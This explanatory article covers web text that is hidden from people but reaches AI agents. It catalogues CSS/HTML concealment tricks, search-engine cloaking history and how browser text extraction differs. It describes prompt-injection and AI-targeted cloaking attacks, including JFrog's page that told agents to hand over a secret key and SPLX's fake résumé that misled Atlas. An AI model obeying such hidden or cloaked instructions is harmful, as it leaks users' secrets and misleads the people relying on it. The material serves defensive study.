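# Web page text hidden from readers but not from AI systems: CSS and HTML tricks

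## How a web page becomes text for a person and for a model

Hidden text on a web page is text that comes from the server or the link but that a person looking at the displayed page cannot see. A familiar example is white letters on a white background. Text can also be hidden in comments in the page's code, far beyond the left edge of the screen, or in the part of the web address after the # sign. Much hidden text is harmless. For example, designers hide long answers until somebody clicks, and they write extra descriptions for software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

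Hidden text began to reach AI models when AI products started opening web pages for their users. These products, called browsing assistants, may work inside a browser or through a separate tool that downloads pages. In many designs, software called an extractor first turns the page into text for the model, and hidden sentences can pass through along with the visible ones. If the hidden sentences contain instructions for the model, this is an indirect prompt injection, in which a model doing a task for one person reads instructions that someone else has put in outside content, such as a web page.

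### From HTML to pixels

A server sends a page as HTML, which is text with tags that mark headings, paragraphs and links. For example, the source of a library notice with one visible line might contain `<p>The library closes at 6 pm.</p>`. Before displaying the page, the browser builds several intermediate structures from the HTML, and it can leave out text at any of them.

The browser first parses the string into the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree of elements and text. Kosaka notes in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* that this step never ends in an error. The parser closes tags that the author left open and repairs bad nesting, so the DOM may already differ from the source. When the parser reaches a script, it normally waits for the script to run before going on, because the script may rewrite the document. Scripts can also keep changing the DOM long after the page has loaded.

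Next the browser applies CSS, the language for colours, sizes and positions, and works out a style for every element. If a page has no CSS of its own, the browser's default style sheet still applies. The HTML Standard of the browser makers' group WHATWG (2025) suggests defaults of black text on a white page and `display:none` for the elements `head`, `meta` and `script`, which keeps them off the screen.

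The browser uses the DOM and the styles to compute the layout tree, a tree of boxes with coordinates and sizes. An element with `display:none` gets no box, but Kosaka notes that one with `visibility:hidden` keeps its box although nobody can see it. *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* (Grigorik, 2014) uses the older name, render tree, and describes it as holding the page's visible content, which is nearly right. The tree can also contain text that isn't in the DOM, such as the word "Hi!" when CSS puts it in front of a paragraph, and this text appears on the screen. The HTML Standard counts an element as "being rendered" if it has any layout box, even if it is off-screen, so a rendered element is not necessarily visible.

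The browser then paints the page. It walks through the layout tree and writes a list of drawing operations, whose order determines what covers what. It turns the list into pixels in separate layers and combines the layers into the final image. Late in this process it applies what Harrelson, in *RenderingNG architecture*, calls visual effects, which are operations on a bitmap such as clipping, opacity and scrolling. Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, divides the work after parsing into twelve stages, and text can pass through nearly all of them without appearing on the screen.

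The browser also builds an accessibility tree for screen readers, a simplified version of the page in which each object has a role (button, heading, link) and usually a name. According to Chromium's *Blink Accessibility*, the browser updates this tree after layout is complete, using both DOM nodes and layout boxes. It does not expose elements to screen readers if CSS hides them with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, or if they carry the attribute `aria-hidden`. However, an element with keyboard focus is always exposed, and hidden text that labels another element still contributes to that element's name. Conversely, `aria-hidden` text appears on the screen but not in the tree, according to the University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques*.

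### Where an extractor can take its text

An extractor can capture the page at any point in this process, and that point determines the page representation, the form in which the model receives the page.

The earliest point at which a tool can take text from a page is the source. A fetch tool, which downloads a page for a model, often runs no browser and so has only the source. The source includes every comment and tag but none of the text that scripts would add. It also isn't enough to determine which text is visible, because the style rules may be in other files. Another problem is its length. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, had 13 models summarise web pages in several representations. With full HTML, 20.3% of the runs ended in errors, against 0.7% with plain text, because the HTML exceeded some models' context windows, the amount of text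 a model can take in at once. Tool builders therefore have good reason to strip the tags, but doing so also removes clues, such as a style attribute, that a sentence was hidden.

The DOM includes whatever scripts have added by the time the extractor reads it, and it holds text regardless of style. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, cite Browser Use, an open-source framework for web agents, and warn that reading page structure can expose agents to content that is hidden, off-screen or visually played down for human visitors. The layout tree, built one step later, records which text has a box, how large the box is and where it lies. Scripts can read an element's text in two ways, one of which takes layout into account. Layout information alone does not show whether something drawn later covers the text.

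Agents that click and type often use the accessibility tree because it is short. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field, "Total Weight (kg)", took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in an accessibility snapshot. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes another advantage of the text form. The code around the model attaches an identifier to each element, so the model can answer with something like `click [1582]`, whereas a model that works from a picture has to find the coordinates. The snapshot omits most of the visual styling.

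A screenshot is the form of a page closest to what a person sees. It shows only the captured area, so an agent may have to scroll to find a button, and it omits the addresses behind links. Software can also read text in an image that people can't see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a detector that compares a document's text with what optical character recognition can read from its rendered image. The recognition software could read letters in colour `#fefefe` on a `#ffffff` background, a difference of one step in 255 that human readers miss, so Murray had to blur low-contrast regions to bring the software's results closer to human sight. *Building Browser Agents* reports that designs now combine screenshots with accessibility snapshots because each misses some information.

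### Why a model may treat page text as an instruction

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the extracted page as a single stream of text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the delimiters and labels between them do not form a hard security boundary. Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a program can send a database its command and its data separately, so that the data never runs as a command. A model has no separate channel for data and only predicts the next token, or piece of a word, from everything before it. Developers do tag web content as tool output and train models to give it no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*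 (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well these tags work. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages in different tags. When the models then read text that was tagged as tool output but written in the style of a user, the probes classified it mostly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. Plain injected commands, however, worked in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, so a model may treat page text as an instruction but often does not.

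Hidden text *reaches* a model when it enters the model's input, and the model *obeys* when it follows the text's instructions. Concealment mainly affects whether the text reaches the model and whether any human notices it. Injection does not require concealment. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks in March 2026, defines the attack by how the text gets to the model. In direct injection, the attacker submits the text to the model, while in indirect injection, the model picks it up during ordinary work. The article also includes a visible "Directive for AI agents", a request that they not follow the malicious commands quoted in the article.

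### The example page

The example page is the library notice with fourteen hidden sentences added. Each gives a wrong closing time and starts with its own letter, from A to N, as in "A: The library closes at 9 pm." None is an instruction, so finding one in a model's input shows only that the text got there. The letter identifies the trick used to hide it. In the code below, "…" stands for "The library closes at 9 pm."

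| Label | Trick | Code | Where it drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | URL fragment | `hours.html#L: …` | Never part of the page |
| I | HTML comment | `<!-- I: … -->` | In the DOM, not for display |
| J | Meta description | `<meta name="description" content="J: …">` | In the DOM, not for display |
| K | JSON-LD | `<script type="application/ld+json">{"description":"K: …"}</script>` | In the DOM, not for display |
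| A | `display:none` | `<p style="display:none">A: …</p>` | Layout: no box |
| N | Closed accordion | `<details><summary>More</summary>N: …</details>` | Layout: contents skipped |
| D | Zero font size | `<p style="font-size:0">D: …</p>` | Layout: no size |
| F | Off-screen position | `<p style="position:absolute; left:-9999px">F: …</p>` | Layout: outside the screen |
| M | Added by script | `<p id="late" style="position:absolute; left:-9999px"></p>`, then in a script file `late.textContent = "M: …"` | Layout: outside the screen |
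| B | `visibility:hidden` | `<p style="visibility:hidden">B: …</p>` | Painting: not drawn |
| C | Zero opacity | `<p style="opacity:0">C: …</p>` | Visual effects: transparent |
| G | Tiny clipped box | `<p style="position:absolute; width:1px; height:1px; overflow:hidden">G: …</p>` | Visual effects: cut off |
| H | Covered text | `<div style="position:relative"><p>H: …</p><div style="position:absolute; inset:0; background:navy"></div></div>` | Final picture: painted over |
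| E | White on white | `<p style="color:white">E: …</p>` | Final picture: no contrast |

Khodayari and colleagues sort the CSS tricks by method and put `display:none` and `visibility:hidden` in one class. Sorting by stage separates them, because only `visibility:hidden` leaves a box in the page layout. The list of fourteen tricks is incomplete. Murray also describes fonts that draw a different letter from the one in the code, and Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in HTTP headers, which the server sends before the page.

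L differs from the others because it comes after the # sign in the address, and the browser doesn't send that part to the library's server. Browsers ordinarily use it to jump to a place on the page. Whoever writes the link chooses the words. The address bar may show them, but the page looks the same with or without them.

The server does deliver I, J and K, but browsers do not display them. A comment is a note for people who read the code. The meta description summarizes the page for search engines and similar software. JSON-LD is structured data, also for search engines, inside a `script` element whose type the browser does not run. W3C's *4.12. Scripting* (2018) calls this a data block, "which is not processed".

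In A and N, the sentence is ordinary page content that the browser leaves out of the layout. The browser gives A no box, so the surrounding text closes up as if A were not there. N sits in a closed accordion, a folding panel that many sites use for questions and answers. MDN's *&lt;details&gt; HTML details disclosure element* explains that the contents show only while the element has the `open` attribute. A visitor can open the panel with a click, and Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2021) proposed making the browser open it automatically when someone searches the page for words inside it.

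D, F and M have boxes and take part in layout, but readers can't see their text. D's letters have no height or width. F is thousands of pixels to the left of the screen, where readers can't scroll. M ends up in the same place as F, but its HTML contains only an empty paragraph, which a script in a separate file fills in after the page has loaded. Any difference between F and M in an extractor's output therefore comes from timing.

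B and C both leave a blank gap the size of the sentence, because the browser reserves space for B without drawing its letters and makes C's letters fully transparent. G's words are in a box one pixel wide and one pixel high, and the browser cuts off whatever extends past it. web.dev's *Hiding and updating content* gives developers a style class for text meant only for screen readers that combines G's one-pixel box with F's off-screen position, so neither trick is proof of bad intent.

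The browser draws H and E in full. A navy panel then covers H, while E is invisible because its letters are white and the page is white by default. B to H and M all count as rendered under the HTML Standard's definition. E is the easiest of them to expose, because selecting the whole page with the mouse will usually highlight it.

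## Hidden keywords and cloaking in web search

Starting in the 1990s, long before AI models read web pages, website owners filled pages with invisible keywords to move up in search results. Search engines responded with written rules, penalties and automatic detection. AI assistants now face a similar problem because they also read pages through software.

A search engine sends out a crawler, a program that downloads pages, and builds an index of the words on each page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), explain how engines scored a page's text. For each word *t* in the query, the engine multiplied the word's share of the page (term frequency, TF) by its rarity across all pages (inverse document frequency, IDF), and then added up the results:

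score = Σ TF(*t*) × IDF(*t*)

Suppose "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of the 40 documents in a collection. In the paper's simple version of TF-IDF, TF is 6/30 = 0.2 and IDF is 40/4 = 10, so the page scores 2 for the query "apple". If the owner adds the word 20 more times, it makes up 26 of 50 words and the score rises to 5.2.

Visitors would notice "apple" repeated 26 times, so site owners hid the extra words. The simplest method was a `font` tag that made the text white on a white page. Other owners used scripts to turn off an element's visibility, or hid links behind transparent images one pixel wide. These methods worked because the indexer took its words from the page's source, regardless of how they were displayed. Owners also stuffed keywords into meta tags, but by 2005 search engines gave these tags little weight or ignored them.

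### Written rules and the removal of BMW's site

Google's guidelines for site owners (2007) prohibited hidden text, hidden links and cloaking, which means sending a crawler one version of a page and people another. Google's current spam policy gives examples of hidden text: white text on a white background, text behind an image, text that CSS moves off the screen, and text with a font size or opacity of zero. Six sentences on the example page (C, D, E, F, H and M) use these tricks or similar ones.

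The guidelines also warned that Google could remove an offending site from its index, and in February 2006 it removed BMW's German site, bmw.de. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, announced the removal on his blog. *Google Puts the Brakes On BMW's Ranking* (Bailor, 2006) reports that the crawler found pages full of text that kept repeating words like *Neuwagen*, German for "new car". When a person opened one of these "doorway pages", a script immediately sent the browser to a different page. Crawlers did not run scripts at the time, so they indexed text that visitors had no time to read. Google also removed the German site of the office equipment maker Ricoh, according to *BMW and Ricoh Germany delisted from Google* (The Register, 2006).

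BMW denied any manipulation. It said the doorway pages led only to relevant pages, so that someone searching for a used car would reach BMW's used-car dealers, according to The Irish Times' *Google removes BMW from results*. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the agency that made the pages defended them on the grounds that the site was in Java and search engines couldn't otherwise read it. IT World Canada reported that Cutts expected Google to ask for a formal request, with details of who had created the pages, before it restored the site. BMW corrected the pages and the site returned. A reader commenting on Cutts's post *Recent reinclusions* said the site had been gone for less than a week and asked whether a small site could expect the same treatment.

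The penalty worked on BMW because the company wanted visitors from Google the following week. To impose it, Google also had to investigate a single site, in a language that its spam team had only recently begun to watch closely.

### Checking a page by rendering it

To detect hidden text automatically, a search engine's crawler has to render each page as a browser does, because the source alone often doesn't show which text is visible. The crawler can then compare a sentence's colour with its background (E on the example page) and check the sentence's size (D), position (F and M) and opacity (C). Covered text (H) takes more work, because the crawler also has to determine what the browser paints on top of it.

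Once the software has found hidden text, the search engine can ignore it when ranking the page. The page's owner then gains nothing from the text, and nobody has to decide whether the owner meant to cheat. In January 2023, Search Engine Roundtable ran the headline "Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page".

Rendering also exposes redirects like BMW's, because the crawler now runs the script and ends up where a visitor would. The search engine still has to determine the redirect's purpose. *A Taxonomy of JavaScript Redirection Spam* (Chellapilla and Maykov) lists innocent uses, such as sending visitors from a company's old site to its new one.

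### Comparing the crawler's copy with a visitor's

Rendering doesn't help against cloaking by the server, because the crawler can only render the copy it received. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term "cloaking" back to at least 1999 and cites an industry journalist who wrote in 2000 that every major search optimisation firm he knew of that charged by results used cloaking.

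A server can tell a crawler from a person in several ways. Each request carries a user-agent string that identifies the visiting software, such as "Googlebot" for Google's crawler. The request also comes from an IP address, which the server can look up in a list of known crawler addresses. Some servers check whether the visitor clicked through from a search result, and others use cookies to recognise returning visitors.

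Comparing a copy of a page downloaded as a crawler with one downloaded as a browser can reveal cloaking, but the copies may also differ for innocent reasons. A college's home page, for example, may feature a different professor on every visit. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006), Wu and Davison therefore downloaded each page four times, alternating between crawler and browser. Differences between the two crawler copies, or between the two browser copies, showed how much the page varied on its own. Wu and Davison computed 162 measurements from the four copies, such as the number of words that appeared in only one copy, and trained a classifier on 1,285 pages they had labelled by hand. In testing on held-back pages, 93% of those the classifier flagged were deceptive (precision), and it caught 85% of all the deceptive pages (recall).

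To avoid downloading four copies of every page, Wu and Davison first compared a single pair and kept only pages whose crawler copy had several extra words. They ran this filter on 4.4 million pages listed in the Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, and it kept 8.3% of them. After the second stage, they estimated that nearly 52,000 pages, a little over 1% of the total, were deceptive. When they tried using only two copies for the whole process, precision on a hand-checked sample fell from 91.5% to 77%, so almost a quarter of the pages flagged would have been false positives. The true number of cloaked pages was probably higher, because the researchers changed only their user-agent string and made every request from a university address. A server that checked IP addresses would have treated them as ordinary visitors.

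By the 2010s many cloakers had reversed the trick, showing crawlers a harmless page and people a scam. Wang and colleagues followed search results for more than five months and found that cloaked pages typically stayed in them for several days. That was evidently long enough to be profitable, because a market for cloaking software developed. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, obtained ten packages from underground sellers at prices from $167 to $13,188. Three relied on the same subscription list of 54,166 crawler addresses, which cost $350 a year and was updated twice a day. Another had a list of more than 50 million addresses belonging to security companies, universities, hosting firms and others.

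To counter this software, the researchers built a detector that visited each page with 11 different profiles, from a simple robot in a data centre to Chrome on home and mobile connections. It compared the text, structure, rendered appearance and chain of redirects across visits. It classified 95.5% of the labelled pages correctly and wrongly flagged 0.9% of those that did not cloak. The researchers then searched for products that attract fraud, such as weight-loss supplements, and found that 11.7% of the top 100 results cloaked against Google's crawler. One of the most common methods was to test whether the visitor ran JavaScript.

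### Hidden text that search engines allow

Google's definition of hidden-text abuse covers text meant solely to manipulate search engines. The policy allows accordions, tabs and slideshows, and Pepper's *Hidden content SEO in 2026* adds tooltips and text for screen readers. N on the example page is therefore acceptable if a real visitor would want to open the panel. Click-to-open menus often use the same `display:none` as A, and web.dev recommends a method for screen-reader text that includes G's one-pixel box. Banning any of these techniques would break useful pages, and blind visitors would lose text written for them.

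Some cloaking is innocent. Some servers leave advertisements out of the crawler's copy, or drop the session identifiers used to tell visitors apart, and both changes make indexing easier. In their earlier *Cloaking and Redirection* (2005), Wu and Davison estimated that 3% of one set of pages and 9% of another used some form of cloaking. When they checked a sample from the second set by hand, nearly a third of the cloaked pages seemed intended to improve their ranking. Penalizing every difference would have hit about two harmless pages for each deceptive one. Some in the industry wanted the strict rule anyway. Wu and Davison cite a 2001 white paper by Alan Perkins, who argued that any cloaking based on the visitor's identity is spam, since its goal is always to influence the ranking. Removing session identifiers is a counterexample, because it only stops the crawler from mistaking one page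 for many.

### Cloaking aimed at AI agents

In 2025 security researchers applied cloaking to AI agents, so that a person sees the ordinary page and the model gets an altered one. Zychlinski (2025), of the software company JFrog, described in *A Whole New World* how a server could recognise an agent. Automated browsers often set a property called `navigator.webdriver` to true. Some vendors publish their agents' user-agent strings and IP addresses. Other signs are a connection from a data centre, an unusual screen size, or a form filled in instantly with no mouse movement.

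Zychlinski then built an internal website that showed people documentation for programmers but gave AI agents a different page. That page had instructions to prove the agent's identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer, and it included the command for reading the key. Zychlinski tested the attack in Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it succeeded with all three. The test was small, with no count of attempts, and newer models have since replaced all three. In the planned attack, the agent would receive the real documentation after handing over the key, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

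In October 2025 the security company SPLX used a simpler method to test AI products that the public uses. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes how SPLX's server checked only the user-agent string to choose which page to send. On a website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane, human visitors saw a normal portfolio, while AI products received a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed made-up failures. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, repeated the false account, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency.

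SPLX also asked Atlas to rank five invented job candidates from their web pages. For one of them, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI visitors a résumé with grander titles and achievements, and she came first with 88 points out of 100. When the researchers gave the model the human-visible résumés as local files, she came last with 26. Both her résumé and the way it reached the model had changed, but the other four candidates received the same scores both times, so the résumé is the likelier cause. SPLX sells AI security and reported only one ranking for each condition, but the result is not surprising, since a model can only judge the text it receives.

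Research suggests that servers can recognise most agents, including many that don't give their names. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to their own sites, along with people and older automation tools. A classifier that used the IP address alone identified the type of visitor 59.6% of the time. Adding details of the encrypted connection and the browser raised this to 99.3%. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, always had a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and signed its requests. The researchers left out the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants because their plain requests made them trivial to detect.

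Recognising an agent from its behaviour takes longer. The detector of Kang and colleagues identified all six of its agents correctly from complete visits, but after three requests its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only somewhat above 60%. A server that alters the first page must therefore identify the agent mainly from its connection. On later pages, the server may also be able to tell which model is behind the agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a site can infer this from the agent's actions, and warns that an attacker could then write text that targets that model's particular weaknesses.

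A user-agent check like SPLX's would miss some products. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's page-fetching software identifies itself by name, while xAI's presents itself as an ordinary browser and connects from more than a thousand networks.

### How far the search remedies carry over

When a search engine's crawler reads a keyword-stuffed page, the immediate effect is a wrong number in an index, and the engine can correct the number or remove the site later. An assistant may act on a page within seconds of reading it. If it has sent a secret key to an attacker, removing the site the next day doesn't undo the leak. The threat of removal is also a weaker deterrent, because an attacker who needs only one visit can abandon the address afterwards, whereas BMW needed to keep its address for its business.

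Search penalties still protect assistants when they rely on search results, because a search engine can remove a bad page before they see it. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that many chatbots seem to take their material from search results instead of visiting the site themselves. The penalties don't help when the user supplies the link or the agent finds it on another site.

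Scrunch (2026), a company that defends separate pages for AI, states that no AI-native platform has a cloaking policy. It argues that none is needed because search cloaking lures people to a page they didn't expect, whereas an AI answer comes directly from the text that the site served. That argument may be fair for a shop that sends a model its price list without the styling. It fails in the case of Natalie Carter, whose employer would have relied on claims that weren't on the page people could open.

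An assistant can compare copies of a page, but doing so is awkward. The second request has to look like a person's and come from an address the attacker can't link to the first. Fayolle and colleagues found that the available disguises often made agents easier to detect. Disguise also causes trouble with honest sites, which want to know who is visiting. The network company Cloudflare, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, criticised Perplexity for hiding its identity and praised ChatGPT for respecting site owners' wishes. Even a detector as good as Google's would raise about one false alarm for every 110 honest pages. A search company can review these later, but an agent would have to stop and ask.

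Vendors could run such checks centrally, since they already keep copies of pages. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another's question, sometimes for a day or longer after the page has changed. This currently helps attackers, who can serve the altered page once, restore the normal one and still reach later users.

Of the search engines' methods, rendering the page is the best suited to AI assistants, because it needs only one copy of the page and can be done before the text reaches the model. It would find white or off-screen sentences, but it would not have helped against JFrog's page or SPLX's résumé, where the false text could be in plain view on the copy the agent received and would also appear in a screenshot of it. Filters for suspicious phrases have a similar gap. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* argues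 that hidden commands no longer work on models, partly because filters catch wording such as "ignore previous instructions", but the altered résumé contained no command. A user who opened the link to check the answer would see the ordinary page.

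## The browser's two text properties, tested on one page

Software that opens a page in a browser can extract the text with a line of JavaScript that reads one of two properties of an HTML element. `textContent` returns all the text that the DOM holds inside the element. `innerText` returns the text "as rendered", meaning after the browser has applied the CSS. On a page with hidden text, the two return different things, and neither matches what a person sees. Web developers long treated them as nearly interchangeable and wrote code that used whichever one the browser offered.

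### What the two properties collect

Perfection Kills' *The poor, misunderstood innerText*, a web developer's comparison from 2015, quotes the DOM specification's definition of `textContent`. An element's `textContent` is the text of all the nodes inside it, in order, except comments and processing instructions (notes for other software). This is roughly the source code without the tags. It keeps spaces and line breaks as the author typed them, includes the contents of `script` and `style` elements, and is unaffected by CSS. The `text()` function in jQuery, a popular JavaScript library, does the same.

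The rules for `innerText` are in WHATWG's *Semantics, structure, and APIs of HTML documents*, a chapter of the HTML Standard. The browser first looks at the element whose `innerText` the script has asked for. If that element has no layout box, the browser returns the same text as `textContent` and stops. If it has one, the browser visits every node inside the element and does the following at each:

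1. It collects text from the node's children, using these same steps.
2. If the node's `visibility` is not `visible`, it adds nothing more.
3. If the node has no layout box, it adds nothing more.
4. If the node is a piece of text, it adds the text in the node's boxes, after CSS has merged repeated spaces and applied any change of capitals.
5. For some elements it adds spacing, such as a line break for `<br>`, a tab between table cells or a blank line between paragraphs.

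Because `innerText` handles the children first, it keeps a visible word inside a hidden paragraph, just as the screen does. Browser makers check these rules with a shared set of tests, each pairing a piece of HTML with the string that `innerText` should return. In Google's *getter tests*, an older copy of the set, `innerText` must return "abc" for a hidden block that contains "123" and a visible "abc".

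`innerText` is also slower, because the browser has to update the page's layout before returning the text. Perfection Kills reports that speed tests often found it dozens of times slower than `textContent`, and advises developers who don't care about styling to use `textContent` instead. An extractor built on this advice will collect more hidden text.

### Sentences A to K

The table shows which sentences a script gets under the standard when it reads each property from the example page's `html` element, which contains the whole page. It also gives the rule or test that decides each `innerText` result.

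| Sentence | In `textContent` | In `innerText` | Basis for the `innerText` result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, `display:none` | Yes | No | Shared test |
| B, `visibility:hidden` | Yes | No | Shared test |
| C, zero opacity | Yes | Yes | Shared test |
| D, zero font size | Yes | Yes | Standard: the text still has a box |
| E, white on white | Yes | Yes | Standard: no step checks colour |
| F, off-screen | Yes | Yes | Standard: off-screen boxes count |
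| G, tiny clipped box | Yes | Yes, but browsers have differed on clipped text | Standard, and a shared test of a similar box |
| H, covered text | Yes | Yes | Standard: no step checks for overlap |
| I, HTML comment | No | No | Shared test |
| J, meta description | No | No | Standard: the words are in an attribute, not a text node |
| K, JSON-LD | Yes | No | Standard: browsers give `script` no box by default |

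`textContent` returns nine of the eleven sentences. `innerText` returns six, C to H, none of which a person can see on the page. `innerText` filters text by its layout, but the tricks in C to H either take effect later, when the browser paints the page, or leave the text with a box that is too small or in the wrong place. B also has a box, and `innerText` omits it only because of a special rule for `visibility`. Perfection Kills found it odd that Chrome and Safari dropped text with `visibility:hidden` but kept text with zero opacity, since both leave a blank space on the page.

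The shared test file has no case for font size or text colour, so the results for D and E are based only on the standard. WebKit's *News from WWDC26* (2026), the release notes for a test version of Apple's Safari browser, offers some support for D. It lists a bug that gave text with `font-size:0` a width when the text contained ligatures, which are letters joined into a single shape, so Safari must lay out text of that size. Perfection Kills provides direct evidence for F. It used a similar trick, moving text 999 pixels to the left with `text-indent`, and the text still appeared in `innerText`.

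The result for G is less certain. Under a shared browser test, innerText should include text in a zero-width box that cuts off its overflow. But according to a comment beside the test, Chrome skipped such boxes when their width or height was zero. Safari has done something similar. zalan (2022), in *HTMLElement.innerText should return the content of a clipped box*, traced the behaviour to code that leaves out fully clipped text. Another developer thought the rule was meant for the browser's search function, which shares that code. The report was still open at its last update, in August 2023. G's box has an area of one pixel, so it may not count as fully clipped. If an attacker set the width to zero, the text could reach a model through one browser but not another.

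K's result depends on the browser's default `display:none` for `script` elements, which the page's author can override. If the author sets `display:block` instead, the script's text should appear in `innerText`, according to the shared tests. It would also appear on the screen unless the author moved it out of sight. Many scripts read from `body` instead of `html`, and `textContent` then omits K too if the JSON-LD block is in the page's head.

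`innerText` also leaves out some visible text. To pass the shared tests, it must omit words that CSS inserts before an element, text typed into a form field, and anything in an `iframe`, which is a separate page shown inside the first. If the library displayed its holiday hours in an `iframe`, a visitor could read them, but an extractor that used only the outer page's `innerText` would return the white sentence E and not the hours.

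### Asking a hidden element for its own text

The table assumes that the script reads from an element that has a box. If it reads `innerText` from a hidden element directly, the browser falls back on `textContent` and returns everything inside:

```
<p id="a" style="display:none">A: The library closes at 9 pm.</p>
document.body.innerText                  // leaves A out
document.getElementById("a").innerText   // "A: The library closes at 9 pm."
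```

The first line is HTML and the other two are JavaScript run on the same page. WHATWG warns that this step "can produce surprising results", but browsers do behave this way. In *InnerText doesn't use the spec definition for "being rendered"*, the Mozilla developer emilio posted Firefox results in which an element with `display:none` returned its full text, "abc".

An extractor can trigger this fallback by accident. To avoid menus and advertisements, a developer might have the script find every paragraph on the page and read `innerText` from each one. A would then come back in full, but B would come back empty because it has a box and so goes through the ordinary steps. A different script might copy the `body`, delete the menus from the copy, and read `innerText` from what is left. The copy isn't attached to the displayed page, so nothing in it has a box. Microsoft's *HTMLElement*, a reference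 page on the property, gives a detached element as an example of one that the browser isn't rendering. `innerText` would therefore ignore CSS, as `textContent` does, and return A and B, along with K if its block was in the body.

Both problems are simple to fix. The script can read `innerText` once from the body of the live page, or check that an element has a box before reading its text. Neither fix works for fetch tools that don't run a browser, because they have no layout to check. The standard specifies the same fallback for programs that don't support CSS.

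### How innerText came to work this way

Microsoft invented `innerText` for Internet Explorer in the 1990s. O'Reilly's reference entry *innerText* dates it to version 4, while O'Callahan (2016), in *innerText*, gives version 5.5 "or maybe earlier". Microsoft didn't propose it for any standard. The developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, later wrote their own incompatible version, which Chrome's engine, Blink, inherited. Opera made `innerText` another name for `textContent`. Firefox lacked `innerText` until version 45, although a user had reported the gap to Mozilla in 2004.

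In August 2010 Adam Barth of Google proposed adding the property to the HTML Standard. Van Kesteren, then at Opera, replied in *Proposal* (2010) that it would need a very solid definition because browsers implemented it differently. The discussion died out, and a second attempt, led by Aryeh Gregor in 2011, also failed. Gregor thought a definition based on what the browser displays would be very hard to write.

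As a result, an extractor could get different hidden text from the same page depending on the browser. According to Perfection Kills, in 2015 Chrome and Safari left out text like A and B. Internet Explorer had always included both, but a preview of Microsoft's next browser dropped A and kept B. Opera would also have returned K before it switched to Chrome's engine.

The people who wanted a standard were mostly thinking of text editors and copying. They needed plain text with line breaks where the reader sees them, which `textContent` doesn't provide. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple said WebKit's developers used `innerText` to save plain-text versions of test pages. WebKit also used the same code for `innerText` and for turning selected text into a string. Perfection Kills argued on these grounds that transparent text belongs in the output, since opacity only affects presentation. That rule is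 reasonable for copying an article but poor for deciding what a model should read, a problem the property's designers weren't trying to solve.

Robert O'Callahan, a Mozilla developer who had doubted in 2010 that the property was useful, wrote both the Firefox version and the specification in 2015. According to the notes kept with the original specification, *innerText*, the web still has no need for the feature, because a JavaScript library could do the conversion. But too many sites already depended on it. Each browser had its own rough imitation of CSS for working out what text to return. The specification instead uses the boxes that the browser's layout has already produced. For elements without boxes, it uses the rule from WebKit and Blink, which is to return `textContent`. The specification's results for A, B and C match those that Perfection Kills had found in Chrome and Safari.

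The browsers have moved closer together since. Chrome's rewrite of `innerText` cut failures from 78 to 6 in a set of 213 shared tests, according to Chrome team figures quoted in a Mozilla bug report. Firefox 63 adopted the standard's test for whether an element is rendered. In April 2026, *innerText getter* (Dumez, 2026) corrected a case in which Safari wrongly used the `textContent` fallback. That correction is one of at least eleven changes to `innerText` in the Safari test version that WebKit announced in June. Most of the others concern line breaks, spacing and drop-down menus. They make `innerText` more predictable across browsers without changing how it handles white or transparent text.

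### Why visibility is hard to compute

An extractor could add its own visibility checks to `innerText`, but these checks are harder to write than the tricks, partly because each trick resembles something ordinary pages do.

A script that reads the text colour of E, the white sentence, gets white. It also needs the background colour, because a rule that removed all white text would delete headings on dark banners. But E's own background colour is `transparent`, which WHATWG makes the default for every element. The script has to go up through the surrounding elements until it finds one with a colour, and for E it finds none and ends at the page's white canvas. This search can miss what is actually behind a sentence, which may be a photograph or a panel that CSS has moved there from another part of the page. The developer also has to decide how much contrast is enough. Letters one shade away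 from white are invisible, as in Murray's test documents, but pale grey small print is readable to some people and not to others.

Overlap raises a similar difficulty, because the panel over H is a separate element. A JavaScript function reports the topmost element at a given point, but only for points currently on the screen. It also skips elements that ignore mouse clicks, so an attacker could cover text with a panel it doesn't report. A panel may even be half transparent and leave the text readable.

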